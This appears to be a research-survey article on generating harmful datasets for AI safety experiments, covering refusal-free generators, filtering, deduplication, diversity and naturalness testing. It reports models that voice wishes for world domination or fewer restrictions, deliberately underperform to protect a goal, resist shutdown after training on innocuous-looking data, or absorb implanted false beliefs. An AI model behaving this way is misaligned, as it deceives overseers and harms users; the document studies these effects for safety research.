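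Researchers supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme examined such defects more systematically in 2026. They tested five existing models: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two Qwen models that other developers had modified to stop them refusing. The behaviours tested included emergent misalignment, compliance with harmful requests, agreement with delusional users and willingness to refuse when instructed.

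Three of the five models showed some misalignment. Jinx, one of the modified Qwen models, was the worst. It suggested crimes to users and said it wanted world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 was misaligned much less often, usually by wishing for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. This model and Jinx often expressed regret about a harmful answer when the user asked about it afterwards, which suggests they had learned to comply without taking on a consistent helpful-only character. Most of the models also supported users who described delusions, and most kept complying with harmful requests when told to refuse them.

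To test whether the training was responsible, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. The trained models showed many of the same faults. Control models trained on the same amount of harmless data rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the faults.

The result appears to conflict with the insecure-code study by Betley and colleagues, in which jailbreak fine-tuning did not cause broad misalignment. The two findings may be compatible, because the misalignment in Haiku was mostly subtle, such as a wish for greater capabilities, and its amount varied with the source of the compliance examples.

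The researchers then tried to teach the models a consistent character. They wrote a detailed description of how a helpful-only model should behave and added questions and answers about it to the training. In another version, they also trained the models on invented documents based on the description. Both approaches reduced misalignment and expressions of regret, and the models became better at following instructions to refuse. Without such instructions, they still complied with most harmful requests. But they still agreed with delusional users, and the models trained on documents more often deliberately underperformed in an arithmetic test when a good result would have threatened a goal they had been given. Even the best models sometimes described themselves as trained to be harmless.

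These tests did not measure the quality of harmful datasets, but several of the faults they found could affect one. For example, helpful-only models often answered a question from a bereaved user without acknowledging the loss, while ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy. If a helpful-only model writes the harmful answers and an ordinary model writes the harmless controls, the two sets may differ in warmth. Using the helpful-only model for both avoids this, but many such models are bad at following instructions to refuse, which is a problem if the controls should include refusals. A misaligned generator may also pass on its traits to models trained on its harmless-looking text, as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports for sequences of numbers.

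### Open models without refusals

Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, and developers have published many versions trained not to refuse. Outside researchers can use these without a company's help, and can keep a copy so that the generator doesn't change during the study.

A model that never refuses can still give harmless answers. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a small model of this kind to write 2,500 answers to harmful questions, 250 in each of ten categories. OpenAI's moderation classifier judged only 1,357 of them (54%) to be harmful. Two people checked 400 of those and agreed that all were harmful. Nobody reviewed the rejected answers in the same way, so some of those may have been harmful too.

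The harmful text can also be monotonous. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *&lt;think&gt; So let's replace this phrase with insult... &lt;/think&gt;*, suppressed refusals in several open models and had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. Qwen3 32B used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in comparable text from people appeared 6,080 times. The researchers then trained other models to turn toxic text into neutral text. The model trained on toxic examples from people scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Models trained on generated toxic versions of the same neutral sentences scored between 0.428 and 0.459. Scores fell as low as 0.322 when the generators started from negative film reviews, but the source text also differed in that case, so the smaller gap is a fairer estimate of the effect of using generated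 text. The study did not compare the generators with unmodified versions, so the repetition may be a general tendency of language models, unrelated to the removal of refusals.

Some evidence suggests that removing refusals changes a model's writing in other ways. In an experiment on stock predictions, a task that provokes no refusals, a Gemma and a Qwen model with refusals removed were 7 to 12 percentage points more optimistic than the originals. They also gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Such a change could make the answers in a bad-advice dataset more confident. In Paulo and colleagues' study of bad advice, the most influential examples tended to be overconfident.

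A generator that rarely refuses can leave a dataset with too few refusals. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for training safety filters, found that an early Mistral model complied with so many harmful requests that refusals were underrepresented. It added 5,200 examples in which Gemma 2 27B refused or redirected the user. This corrected the balance but may have given many of the refusals a different style from the harmful answers.

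### Adapting existing text

Researchers can avoid some refusals by starting from existing material, as Betley and colleagues did with their coding prompts. Reusing a dataset also makes results easier to compare.

Using text written by people also avoids having to instruct a model to produce the harm. Wang and colleagues took 6,000 human-written functions with security flaws from real software, choosing the ones that GPT-4o judged least secure. The functions had no accompanying user requests, so GPT-4o wrote requests to fit them.

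Models fine-tuned on four of the human datasets were less incoherent and less misaligned when GPT-4o had first made minimal changes to the answers, even though many of the changes were almost imperceptible. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original text differed too much from what the trained model would have written. Light rewriting may solve that problem, but it adds a model's writing to data that researchers had chosen because people wrote it.

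### Terms, access and what a paper should report

Legal terms can rule out a model that would otherwise be suitable. *Aegis2.0* built its own combination of labelling models because of licence restrictions on WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful requests and answers. Researchers who use a commercial generator need to check whether its terms permit requests for harmful text and whether they permit training another model on the output. A paper should mention any exception the provider granted for safety research, since others may not be able to repeat the work without one.

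Helpful-only versions of commercial models are harder to obtain, so most readers can't regenerate data from them. Publishing the dataset largely solves this for mild harms, and OpenAI has released its bad-advice data and the code that generated it. Publishing instructions on chemical attacks would be dangerous, so readers have to rely on the paper's description.

That description should name the generator and its exact version. The appendix on data generation in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* refers only to "a helpful-only model", so readers can't look up the model's known defects. *PersonaHate* is more detailed but still unclear, because its text lists Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B among its generators, while its results table lists Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

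A paper should also give the refusal rate for each topic, and for each level of severity if the plan distinguished them, because an overall rate can hide that refusals have removed almost all the examples on one topic. The rate also depends on how the researchers worded their requests. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of requests with one prompt design and 29.5% with another, so a refusal rate from one study is a poor guide to how often the same model will refuse in the next.

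Finally, researchers should report what they did with refusals and with answers that included warnings. They may have deleted these responses, repeated the requests, written new requests or used a more permissive model. If a second model supplied the missing answers, examples on the topics the first model refused will be in the second model's style, so researchers should report how many examples on each topic came from each model.

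## Filtering the raw output and keeping it varied

A generator's raw output usually includes refusals, garbled text, answers that turned out harmless and many near-copies of the same example. Removing them takes several steps, and each can change which kinds of harm remain in the dataset.

### From raw answers to a finished dataset

Askin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to fill their grid of three domains and four tasks. The model wrote prompts and answers together, ten pairs per call. Its instructions for each combination of domain and task included a pool of topics, the main type of risk and three sample pairs. The researchers set the temperature to 1.0, so the model sampled tokens according to the probabilities it computed, rather than always picking the most probable token as it would at 0.

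A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored every candidate from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, using a separate rubric for each of the 12 combinations. The researchers kept harmful candidates only if they scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, much the same cut-offs that Betley and colleagues used to count misaligned answers. They also dropped refusals, empty answers and candidates whose scores they couldn't read.

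The same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, later counted the fine-tuned models' misaligned answers using the same cut-offs. Any quirk in its judging, such as marking down confident-sounding answers, would therefore affect both the training data and the measurement. A human annotator and a second model mostly agreed with the judge about test answers, but neither check covered the training candidates.

For summaries, Askin and colleagues relaxed the alignment threshold to 40. When they reviewed summaries by hand, they found that the stricter threshold was rejecting some that were harmful because of what they left out. Suppose a passage reports that a supplement eased joint pain in a small trial but injured some patients' livers, and the summary mentions only the pain relief. Every sentence in the summary is true, so a judge looking for dangerous statements may give it an alignment score of 35. The looser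 threshold also left the researchers with enough examples.

The change risks letting in summaries that are merely incomplete, since any short summary omits something. It also creates a mismatch with the test, which still counted only answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. A model that perfectly reproduced a training summary with a score of 35 would not count as misaligned.

### Removing near-duplicates

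Exact copies are easy to find, but generators often repeat a question in different words. To catch these repeats, Askin and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a small model that converts a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

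The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Askin and colleagues' limit of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees.

They removed duplicates with a greedy keep-first procedure. It keeps the first candidate, then compares each later one with everything kept so far and discards it if any similarity exceeds the limit. Take three invented questions, which are shorter than real candidates because they have no answers attached:

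- A: "Can I stop taking my antidepressant now that I feel well?"
- B: "I feel well now, so can I stop my antidepressant tablets?"
- C: "I feel well now, so can I stop my tablets?"

Suppose the similarity is 0.94 between A and B, 0.93 between B and C, and 0.86 between A and C. In the order A, B, C, the procedure keeps A, discards B as too close to A, and keeps C. In the order B, A, C, it keeps B and discards A and C. The order therefore affects both how many examples remain and which ones. Researchers who want to keep the most plausible version of each question can first sort the candidates from most to least plausible.

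A similarity limit of 0.92 removes close paraphrases but leaves different questions about the same danger, so a dataset could still contain hundreds of questions about stopping antidepressants. How much a given limit removes depends on the text and the encoder. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, tried several limits on 1,000 generated ideas for sustainable packaging. A limit of 0.80 left 869 ideas, 0.90 left 994 and 0.95 left 999. In *ELTEX* (2025), which describes a way of generating cybersecurity messages, a limit of 0.9 left only 60–70% of the output. Before using a limit from another study, researchers need to read some of their own pairs that score just above and below it.

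A limit that is too strict can leave too little data. Lingo and Chhajer also generated exam questions and trained a classifier to sort them into categories. With a limit of 0.85, they had 54 training examples, and the classifier scored 12.7% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Raising the limit to 0.90 left 164 examples and increased the score to 44.9%.

Removing paraphrases also protects the test, because a test prompt that paraphrased a training prompt would partly measure memorisation. After removing duplicates, Askin and colleagues sampled 4,500 examples for each of the 12 combinations, or 54,000 in all. They don't report how many candidates they started with, so readers can't tell how selective the filtering was.

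### Why generators repeat themselves

Duplicate removal can't supply cases that the generator never wrote. Lingo and Chhajer asked GPT-5 mini for 200 batches of five exam questions, each in a separate conversation. The questions were distinct for about the first 30 batches, but by batch 50 the same structures were recurring with small changes. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for packaging ideas.

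One cause is that each conversation starts without any record of the others, so the model keeps returning to its most probable answers. Training chat models to give answers that people prefer can make this worse. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such training often concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred responses, an effect called mode collapse. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, output can be more varied than the text it is supposed to match.

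Researchers also disagree about how severe the problem is. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analyzes 1.1 million poems from 16 models and finds that the poems relied heavily on a small set of stock words, opening phrases and rhymes. The less common poems were still remarkably diverse, so the models could write more varied poems than they usually did. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a prominent claim that language models give similar answers to open-ended questions. Much of the apparent sameness came from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally differ more. Some sameness remained under a fairer comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

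A judge that scores examples one at a time will miss repetition among them, so researchers have to measure variety across the whole dataset. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs can each score well even though they have become nearly identical.

### Ways to get more variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make the output more varied, but it mostly changes the wording. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares four ways of generating values such as usernames, locations and currencies. Sampling at temperature 1.0 alone gave the least variety on average. For currencies, it produced about as much variety as an even choice between two options, while the best method produced 20 different values out of 20.

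Topic lists work better because they make the generator cover cases it would otherwise neglect. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, needed about 300 million tokens of documents showing AI systems misbehaving. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list 500 behaviours for each topic and 100 types of document, such as chat logs and terminal sessions. Combining the two lists gives up to 50,000 assignments, and an open model, Hermes 4 70B, wrote four documents for each assignment they used. However, the dataset will contain little that isn't on the list, and a list written by a language model can also be repetitive.

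Giving the model different personas can make its output more varied. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) generated harmful comments for online discussions by giving the model an invented user with a background and interests, along with one of six trolling strategies. Across 3,000 comments from GPT-4o, personas increased the vocabulary from 4,707 words to 6,902 and produced a more even mix of harms. When the researchers asked for openly abusive content, which GPT-4o often refused to write, the vocabulary grew proportionally much more, from 152 words to 2,152.

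Some of this gain probably comes from the strategies, which act as a short list of topics. Extra detail in the personas may add little. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that personas made the vocabulary more varied, especially with larger models, but detailed personas did hardly better than brief ones.

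Iterative prompting shows the generator some of its earlier outputs and asks for something different. Before each batch, Lingo and Chhajer's system listed the ten most recent ideas, five from overused areas and the number of ideas in each category. It also discarded ideas that the model itself rated as obvious. On packaging, the full system produced 18 clusters of related ideas, compared with 9 from removing duplicates alone. Both methods eliminated near-duplicates between early and late batches, so a dataset can be free of them and still be narrow.

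However, the cluster counts are fragile. Three runs with no remedy produced 2, 14 and 17 clusters, and counting smaller clusters reversed the ranking in favor of the unassisted generator. Iterative prompting also slows generation because each batch depends on earlier ones, whereas Askin and colleagues could run 32 calls at once. A simpler version is to list phrases to avoid, as Checkervarty did with 25 openings the generator had already used.

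Rewriting real text draws on the variety in what people write. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that online posts rewritten to remove toxic content were much more diverse than a fully generated set of conversations, and slightly more diverse than the original posts. Building a harmful dataset would require rewriting text to add harmful content, which the comparison didn't cover.

Using several generators can bring in different habits and subjects, but the benefit depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Checkervarty combined sets of 50 examples from four generators and measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). For high-stakes situations, average AUROC rose from 0.838 with one generator to 0.939 with four. The combined set was four times as large, but size alone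 doesn't explain the gain, since no single generator exceeded 0.900 even with 590 examples from the same kind of prompt. For harmful replies, combining generators made little difference. For replies that fail to follow instructions, the combined set did worse than one generator's 50 examples on four of six tests.

### Coverage and the amount of data a probe needs

Checkervarty also investigated why probes need much more data for some of these three concepts (high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction-following) than for others. Each concept had four to six test sets, each covering a different kind of case, for a total of 14 sets and 6,462 conversations. For instruction-following, these cases included needless refusals, answers that contradict a supplied passage and answers to an earlier question instead of the latest one. Checkervarty trained the probes on 10 to 590 generated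 examples, usually with eight random draws at each size.

Probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B needed more training data for instruction-following than for high-stakes situations or harmful replies. They needed a median of 164 examples to reach half of their eventual improvement on instruction-following, compared with 22 for the other two. With prompts that described the test cases, cutting the training data from 590 examples to 80 lowered the average AUROC by 0.076 to 0.208 for instruction-following, depending on the generator, but by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies. Instruction-following also needed the most data on three smaller models, in the cases where probes could learn it.

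Instruction-following might simply be harder to learn. To test this, Checkervarty trained probes for each test set on three sets of generated examples: the matching kind alone, a mixture of all kinds, and that mixture without the matching kind. The table gives medians for each concept, and "examples needed" again means the number required for half the improvement.

| | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
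|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, matching kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Examples needed, mixture of kinds | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Improvement kept without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A probe needed about as few examples to learn a single kind of case for instructions as for the other concepts. But for instructions, examples of one kind helped less with the other kinds. Training a probe to spot needless refusals teaches it little about spotting answers that contradict a passage, so most of a mixed dataset is of little use for learning any one kind.

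Checkervarty estimated how much of the gap is due to coverage by comparing base-10 logarithms of the number of examples needed. In mixed data, instruction-following needed about ten times as many examples as the other concepts, a logarithmic difference of 0.99. With only the matching kind of data, it needed about 1.6 times as many, a difference of 0.21. Coverage therefore accounts for (0.99 − 0.21) / 0.99, or 79%, of the gap. With real conversations in place of generated ones, the share was 66%.

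Researchers can use this to plan a dataset before they have any real test data. They list the kinds of case, generate a few examples of each, train a probe on one kind and test it on the others. If there are K kinds and the resulting AUROC is T, the mixed dataset needs roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind would. When T is 1, every kind covers the others and R is 1. When T is 0.5, no kind helps with another and R equals K. For harmful replies, with four kinds and T at 0.86, the formula gives 1.8, close to the measured 2.1. It is less reliable for instructions, where it gives 3.0 and the measured median across test sets was 6.3. On generated data, the estimate was within a factor of two for 8 of 13 test sets, so it is useful for deciding between dozens and hundreds of examples but not for setting an exact number.

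Having enough examples of every kind still doesn't guarantee a good probe. The probes Checkervarty trained on real conversations of the matching kind levelled off at an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Those trained on generated conversations levelled off at a median of 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the concept, and more examples of the same kind didn't close the gap. The generated conversations evidently lacked something present in the real ones. The study covers only three concepts and doesn't address how much variety a fine-tuning dataset needs.

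### Harm that the judge doesn't recognise

A filter can undo the variety researchers worked to create, because it usually removes some kinds of example more than others. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a set of questions about German law at four levels of difficulty. A model reviewer cut 31,777 candidates to 23,905. Most rejections were at the two easiest levels, where paraphrases were common, and all 441 of the hardest questions passed. The uneven filtering probably did little damage in this case, since many of the rejected questions were redundant.

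When the data is meant to be harmful, filtering is more likely to remove the difficult cases. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), which covers data for training safety filters, drops an example labelled unsafe if a panel of language models doesn't recognise it as unsafe. This removes mislabelled harmless examples, but also harmful ones that the panel misses. A safety filter trained on the remaining data may miss the same kinds of harm.

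Results from Lee and colleagues show how large the loss could be. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged 96.8% of the persona-based trolling comments harmful. Five people who read 100 comments, half of them trolling, identified the harmful ones correctly in 96% of cases by majority vote. Yet four widely used automatic detectors caught only 13.5% of the trolling comments on average, even at a sensitive setting. The best of them, Google's Perspective API, caught 19.9%. A researcher who used it as a filter would have kept only comments that existing detectors could already recognise, and discarded about 2,400 of every 3,000, nearly all of them harmful.

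Editing can have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues asked for a list of risky advice that sounded realistic, but their later instructions for writing and revising the documents required the harm to be severe and unmistakable. That may suit their purpose of teaching a model that misbehaviour belongs to a specially marked context. It would be a poor way to make data for studying subtle harm, because the revision would tend to make subtle examples blatant.

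Some filters make no measurable difference. Checkervarty tested a word-counting filter, similar to the one McKenzie and colleagues used, on 43 datasets. It changed AUROC by an average of −0.0001, with an uncertainty of 0.0024. Those datasets came from generators meant to fool a probe, so they may have had fewer obvious word clues to remove.

Researchers can test whether their results depend on the judge by running a second one. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a study of what AI agents should have permission to do, took 100 random examples before filtering and compared two models' decisions to keep or reject them. The models agreed on 91%. Sampling after filtering would have left out any examples the first judge had wrongly rejected. The researchers also counted 1,542 rejected examples and 2,871 kept, and checked that the kept examples weren't concentrated in one field.

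Two language models can still make the same mistakes, so people should also read some of the rejected answers. They should sample separately from each task and each intended severity level, since an overall sample may contain too few subtle examples to reveal a problem. If most of the rejected answers in one group are harmful, the researchers can change the rubric or threshold for that group, as Askin and colleagues did for summaries, and report the change.

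## Testing whether the data look real

Harmful examples that pass every filter can still look artificial. A reviewer might ask whether a user would send the prompt, whether a capable assistant could have given the answer, or whether the dataset as a whole resembles real training data. The answers can differ. For example, if 6,000 users all ask about flickering dashboard lights, each exchange may be believable, but no company would train a general-purpose assistant on the whole dataset.

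### Would a user ask this?

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects measurements of political bias, describes a test in which annotators rank three prompts by how likely a real person is to have typed each one. The instructions tell annotators not to treat polish as a sign of a machine, because many real users ask for help with writing and their requests can be formal and detailed. The instructions also tell them not to assume that each group of three contains a fixed number of real prompts.

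Such tests need real text as a baseline, because people often mistake real users for machines. *PersonaForge* (2026), which presents a system for simulating users, reports a blind study in which annotators judged 72% of the simulated conversations and 75% of the real ones to involve a real user. Without the baseline, 72% would look mediocre. Two other versions of the simulator scored 66% and 62%. The study had only 16 conversations in each group, too few to distinguish 72% from 75%.

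Harmful prompts may also state their purpose too plainly. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. Researchers have also used these test sets as starting material for other datasets.

Golchin and Wetter counted the most frequent words and short phrases in the two collections. Openly criminal phrases such as "commit identity theft" were very common, as were phrases like "without getting caught", whose individual words aren't suspicious. The researchers argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write this way, but word counts can't establish that without a comparison to malicious requests from real users. Either way, a detector trained on such repetitive requests might learn little more than the stock phrases.

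Many of the requests were also near-copies of one another. Golchin and Wetter compared the requests within each collection at several similarity thresholds, counting a request as duplicated if it matched at least one other. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicated. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had less duplication, with 16% of its requests duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K comparison sample.

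Some of the contrast may come from the format, because one-line commands can vary less than math word problems. Still, a model that refuses one of several near-copies will probably refuse the rest, so a refusal rate based on AdvBench counts nearly the same success many times.

### Could a capable assistant have given this answer?

OpenAI's bad-advice data includes obviously and subtly incorrect answers to the same questions, so researchers can compare unbelievable and believable answers directly. In one example, a user gets frequent nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously incorrect answer recommends more time in the sauna so that the body adapts. The subtly incorrect one attributes the nosebleeds to a spike in blood pressure and recommends a daily low dose of aspirin beforehand to stop blood vessels from bursting. The explanation sounds medical, but aspirin hinders clotting and would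 make the bleeding worse.

Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtle errors than on obvious ones, but the difference is hard to attribute to subtlety alone. The aspirin advice, for instance, is arguably more dangerous than the sauna advice as well as harder to spot.

The scoring may also have contributed to the gap between the two kinds of error. Wang and colleagues replaced absurd or satirical answers with newly sampled ones, as they did for off-topic answers, garbled text and refusals, because their early tests had flagged many absurd answers as misaligned when the model seemed to be trolling rather than malicious. That choice is reasonable, but absurd or satirical answers were more common after training on obvious errors, so counting them as misaligned might have narrowed the gap or eliminated it.

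Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, repeated the comparison on GPT-4o with mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Each training set had 6,000 examples. Between 10% and 90% were correct, and the rest contained either only obvious errors or only subtle ones. Subtle errors led to less aligned answers than obvious ones in finance and law, but not in health. When most of the data was incorrect, models trained on subtle errors also gave better answers in the subject they were trained on than models trained on obvious errors, perhaps because a subtly wrong answer still contains much correct information.

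The paper contradicts itself about the effect of small amounts of bad data, so its figures need some caution. Its abstract reports that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically harms performance in the subject, but its results section calls the effect insignificant. Together, the two studies suggest that believable errors cause misalignment at least as effectively as cartoonish ones, although the difference is small and varies by subject.

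### Comparing whole datasets

Conversations that are believable individually can still be unrealistic as a group, for example if no user ever makes a typing error, gets annoyed or changes their mind. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole collections of simulated and real conversations. The researchers have a simulated user attempt the task from each real conversation, then compare the two collections on eight features, including length, emotion, errors and what the user knows. This shows which features are unrealistic, but it requires real conversations about the same tasks.

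In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, looked for datasets that read like ordinary training data but make a model misbehave in some unrelated way. They released 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers. Together, the datasets produce eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or reacting with distress to criticism. The team also developed a measure that gives each dataset a single rating.

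To rate naturalness, they showed a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, two complete datasets at a time, both aimed at the same behaviour. The judge chose which looked more like real data for training a general-purpose assistant. Its five options ranged from "clearly the first" to "clearly the second" and gave the first dataset 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points. Every dataset was compared 16 times, initially with random datasets and then with ones that had similar ratings.

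A Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons, turns these results into ratings. It assigns each dataset a positive strength s, chosen so that the formula

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

fits the results as well as possible. Ye and colleagues converted strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players:

rating = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(s)

The probability then depends only on the difference d between the two ratings:

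P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If A and B have equal ratings, each should win 50% of the time. With a lead of 100 points, A is 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, times as strong as B and should win 1.78 / 2.78, or about 64%, of the time. With a lead of 400 points, A is ten times as strong and should win 10 / 11, or about 91%, of the time. Because the judge could also give partial points, these percentages are average scores rather than shares of outright wins.

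The judge's individual verdicts were unreliable. Ye and colleagues had it compare some pairs of datasets in both orders. In 41.7% of the 2,899 pairs where it had a clear preference both times, it picked a different dataset when the order was reversed. A bias towards the first dataset explains little of this, since the first won only 53% of comparisons. Most of the inconsistency was noise, which averages out over repeated comparisons.

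After 16 comparisons, the typical standard error of a rating was 67 points, while the standard deviation of ratings within one behaviour was 151 to 247 points. The ratings can therefore separate the most natural datasets from the least natural, but can't reliably rank two datasets 100 points apart, because the uncertainty in the difference is nearly as large as the difference.

For comparison, Ye and colleagues also rated samples from Tulu 3, a public collection of real training data for assistants, and from Betley and colleagues' insecure-code data. Many of the new datasets scored as high for naturalness as Tulu 3, while the insecure code often scored too low to appear on the charts.

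That rating doesn't show that the vulnerabilities look unnatural. The judge was assessing whether the data suited a general-purpose assistant, and a dataset of only code, without explanations, would probably score badly even if all the code were secure. Rating the matched secure-code dataset would show how much the vulnerabilities lowered the score. The result does show that the best-known harmful dataset is a poor imitation of an ordinary training set, which matters when researchers use it to argue that a developer could cause emergent misalignment by accident.

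### Whether the judge can be trusted

Ye and colleagues generated thousands of candidates and used an open model, Gemma 4 31B, to score them during the search. Selecting for high scores tends to favour whatever the judge overrates. If a judge slightly prefers polite openings, for example, repeated selection will fill the data with them, and the scores will rise without the data becoming more natural. The final naturalness ratings therefore came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which had played no part in the search. The same precaution applies when a researcher keeps revising harmful examples until a judge accepts them.

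A new judge can still have the same biases as the old one, so the team also recruited 25 machine-learning researchers to compare the datasets. The team excluded four who failed an attention check, and the remaining 21 each compared four pairs of datasets, for a total of 84 comparisons. The researchers agreed with the judge in 54% of comparisons, disagreed in 23% and saw no difference in 24%.

When people had a preference, they agreed with the judge about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is moderate support for the judge, but the team had selected pairs with clearly different ratings, so agreement would probably be lower on closer pairs. The judge is useful for finding datasets that look plainly artificial, but a small improvement in its rating is weak evidence that people would notice any difference.

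A comparison with real data is also unreliable if every real example is well behaved, because a judge can then identify the generated ones by looking for misconduct. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which tests AI agents by artificially continuing real work sessions, addresses this by including misconduct in both the real and the generated sessions. Of its 30 real comparison sessions, 20 are harmless and 10 show the agent misbehaving. The researchers measure how often a judge mistakes the artificial session for the real one, and a rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell them apart. They also rate the original session that each test continues, to see whether the continuation made it less realistic.

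File formats can be just as revealing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a judge to compare artificial test conversations with real user conversations. The researchers balance the order within pairs, standardise the order of the data fields in some of the files, and repeat the comparison without the technical material surrounding the conversation. A comparable test for a dataset of bad medical advice would use the same formatting throughout and include genuine bad advice among the real examples.

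### Natural data can still change other models

A dataset can look ordinary and still be harmful. One of Ye and colleagues' datasets contains everyday questions with unremarkable answers, and the judge rated it as natural as real training data. A model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

People also found it harder to identify the effects of more natural datasets. The 21 researchers tried to pick each dataset's effect from a list of eight behaviours, and a guess counted as correct if the dataset produced that behaviour, even if it had been made to produce another. They were right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. They beat chance by 22 percentage points on the least natural third of the datasets, but by only 7 on the most natural third.

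The team had found all the datasets by training a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, so the effects could have been peculiar to it. To check, they trained two Llama models and three larger Qwen models on the same data. They counted an effect as transferring if the behaviour became significantly more common than in the same model before training. The effect transferred to all five models for 72% of the datasets. This share varied by behaviour, from 55% for encouraging drunk driving to 85% for answering as if living in the nineteenth century. It was 53% for datasets where all three AI auditors had failed to identify the behaviour, compared with 84% where the auditors had identified it.

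These figures probably overstate the effect of the particular datasets. Ye and colleagues later found that, for some behaviours, a model fine-tuned on ordinary data could pass their test, so for an extended version of the collection they required a larger effect than ordinary data produced. When they retrained the original small model on 540 datasets from the extended collection, 66% produced the intended behaviour again under the stricter rule. Many of the effects were also modest. Even so, a dataset's appearance is evidently a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

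### Invented documents and believable facts

Some harmful datasets consist of documents instead of conversations, including those used to train half of the *AuditBench* models. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a generator produces news articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if a false claim were true. The trained model learns to predict this text, as in pretraining, and researchers hope it will come to treat the claim as true. With these datasets, researchers have to consider both how believable the claim is and how real the documents look.

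Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, which they usually implanted in Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. For each claim they used 40,000 generated documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims came from four groups:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
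| Conceivable but false earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

The researchers checked whether a model applied the claim in related tasks. A model taught to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, might have to write code for a smart oven. They also told the models that their training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim over several turns. Most implanted beliefs survived, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

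Slocum and colleagues also looked inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training probes to separate false statements from true ones. The probes identified most of the implanted claims as false. The exceptions were the most believable claims, which included all the events after the model's knowledge ended and three of the five earlier events. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

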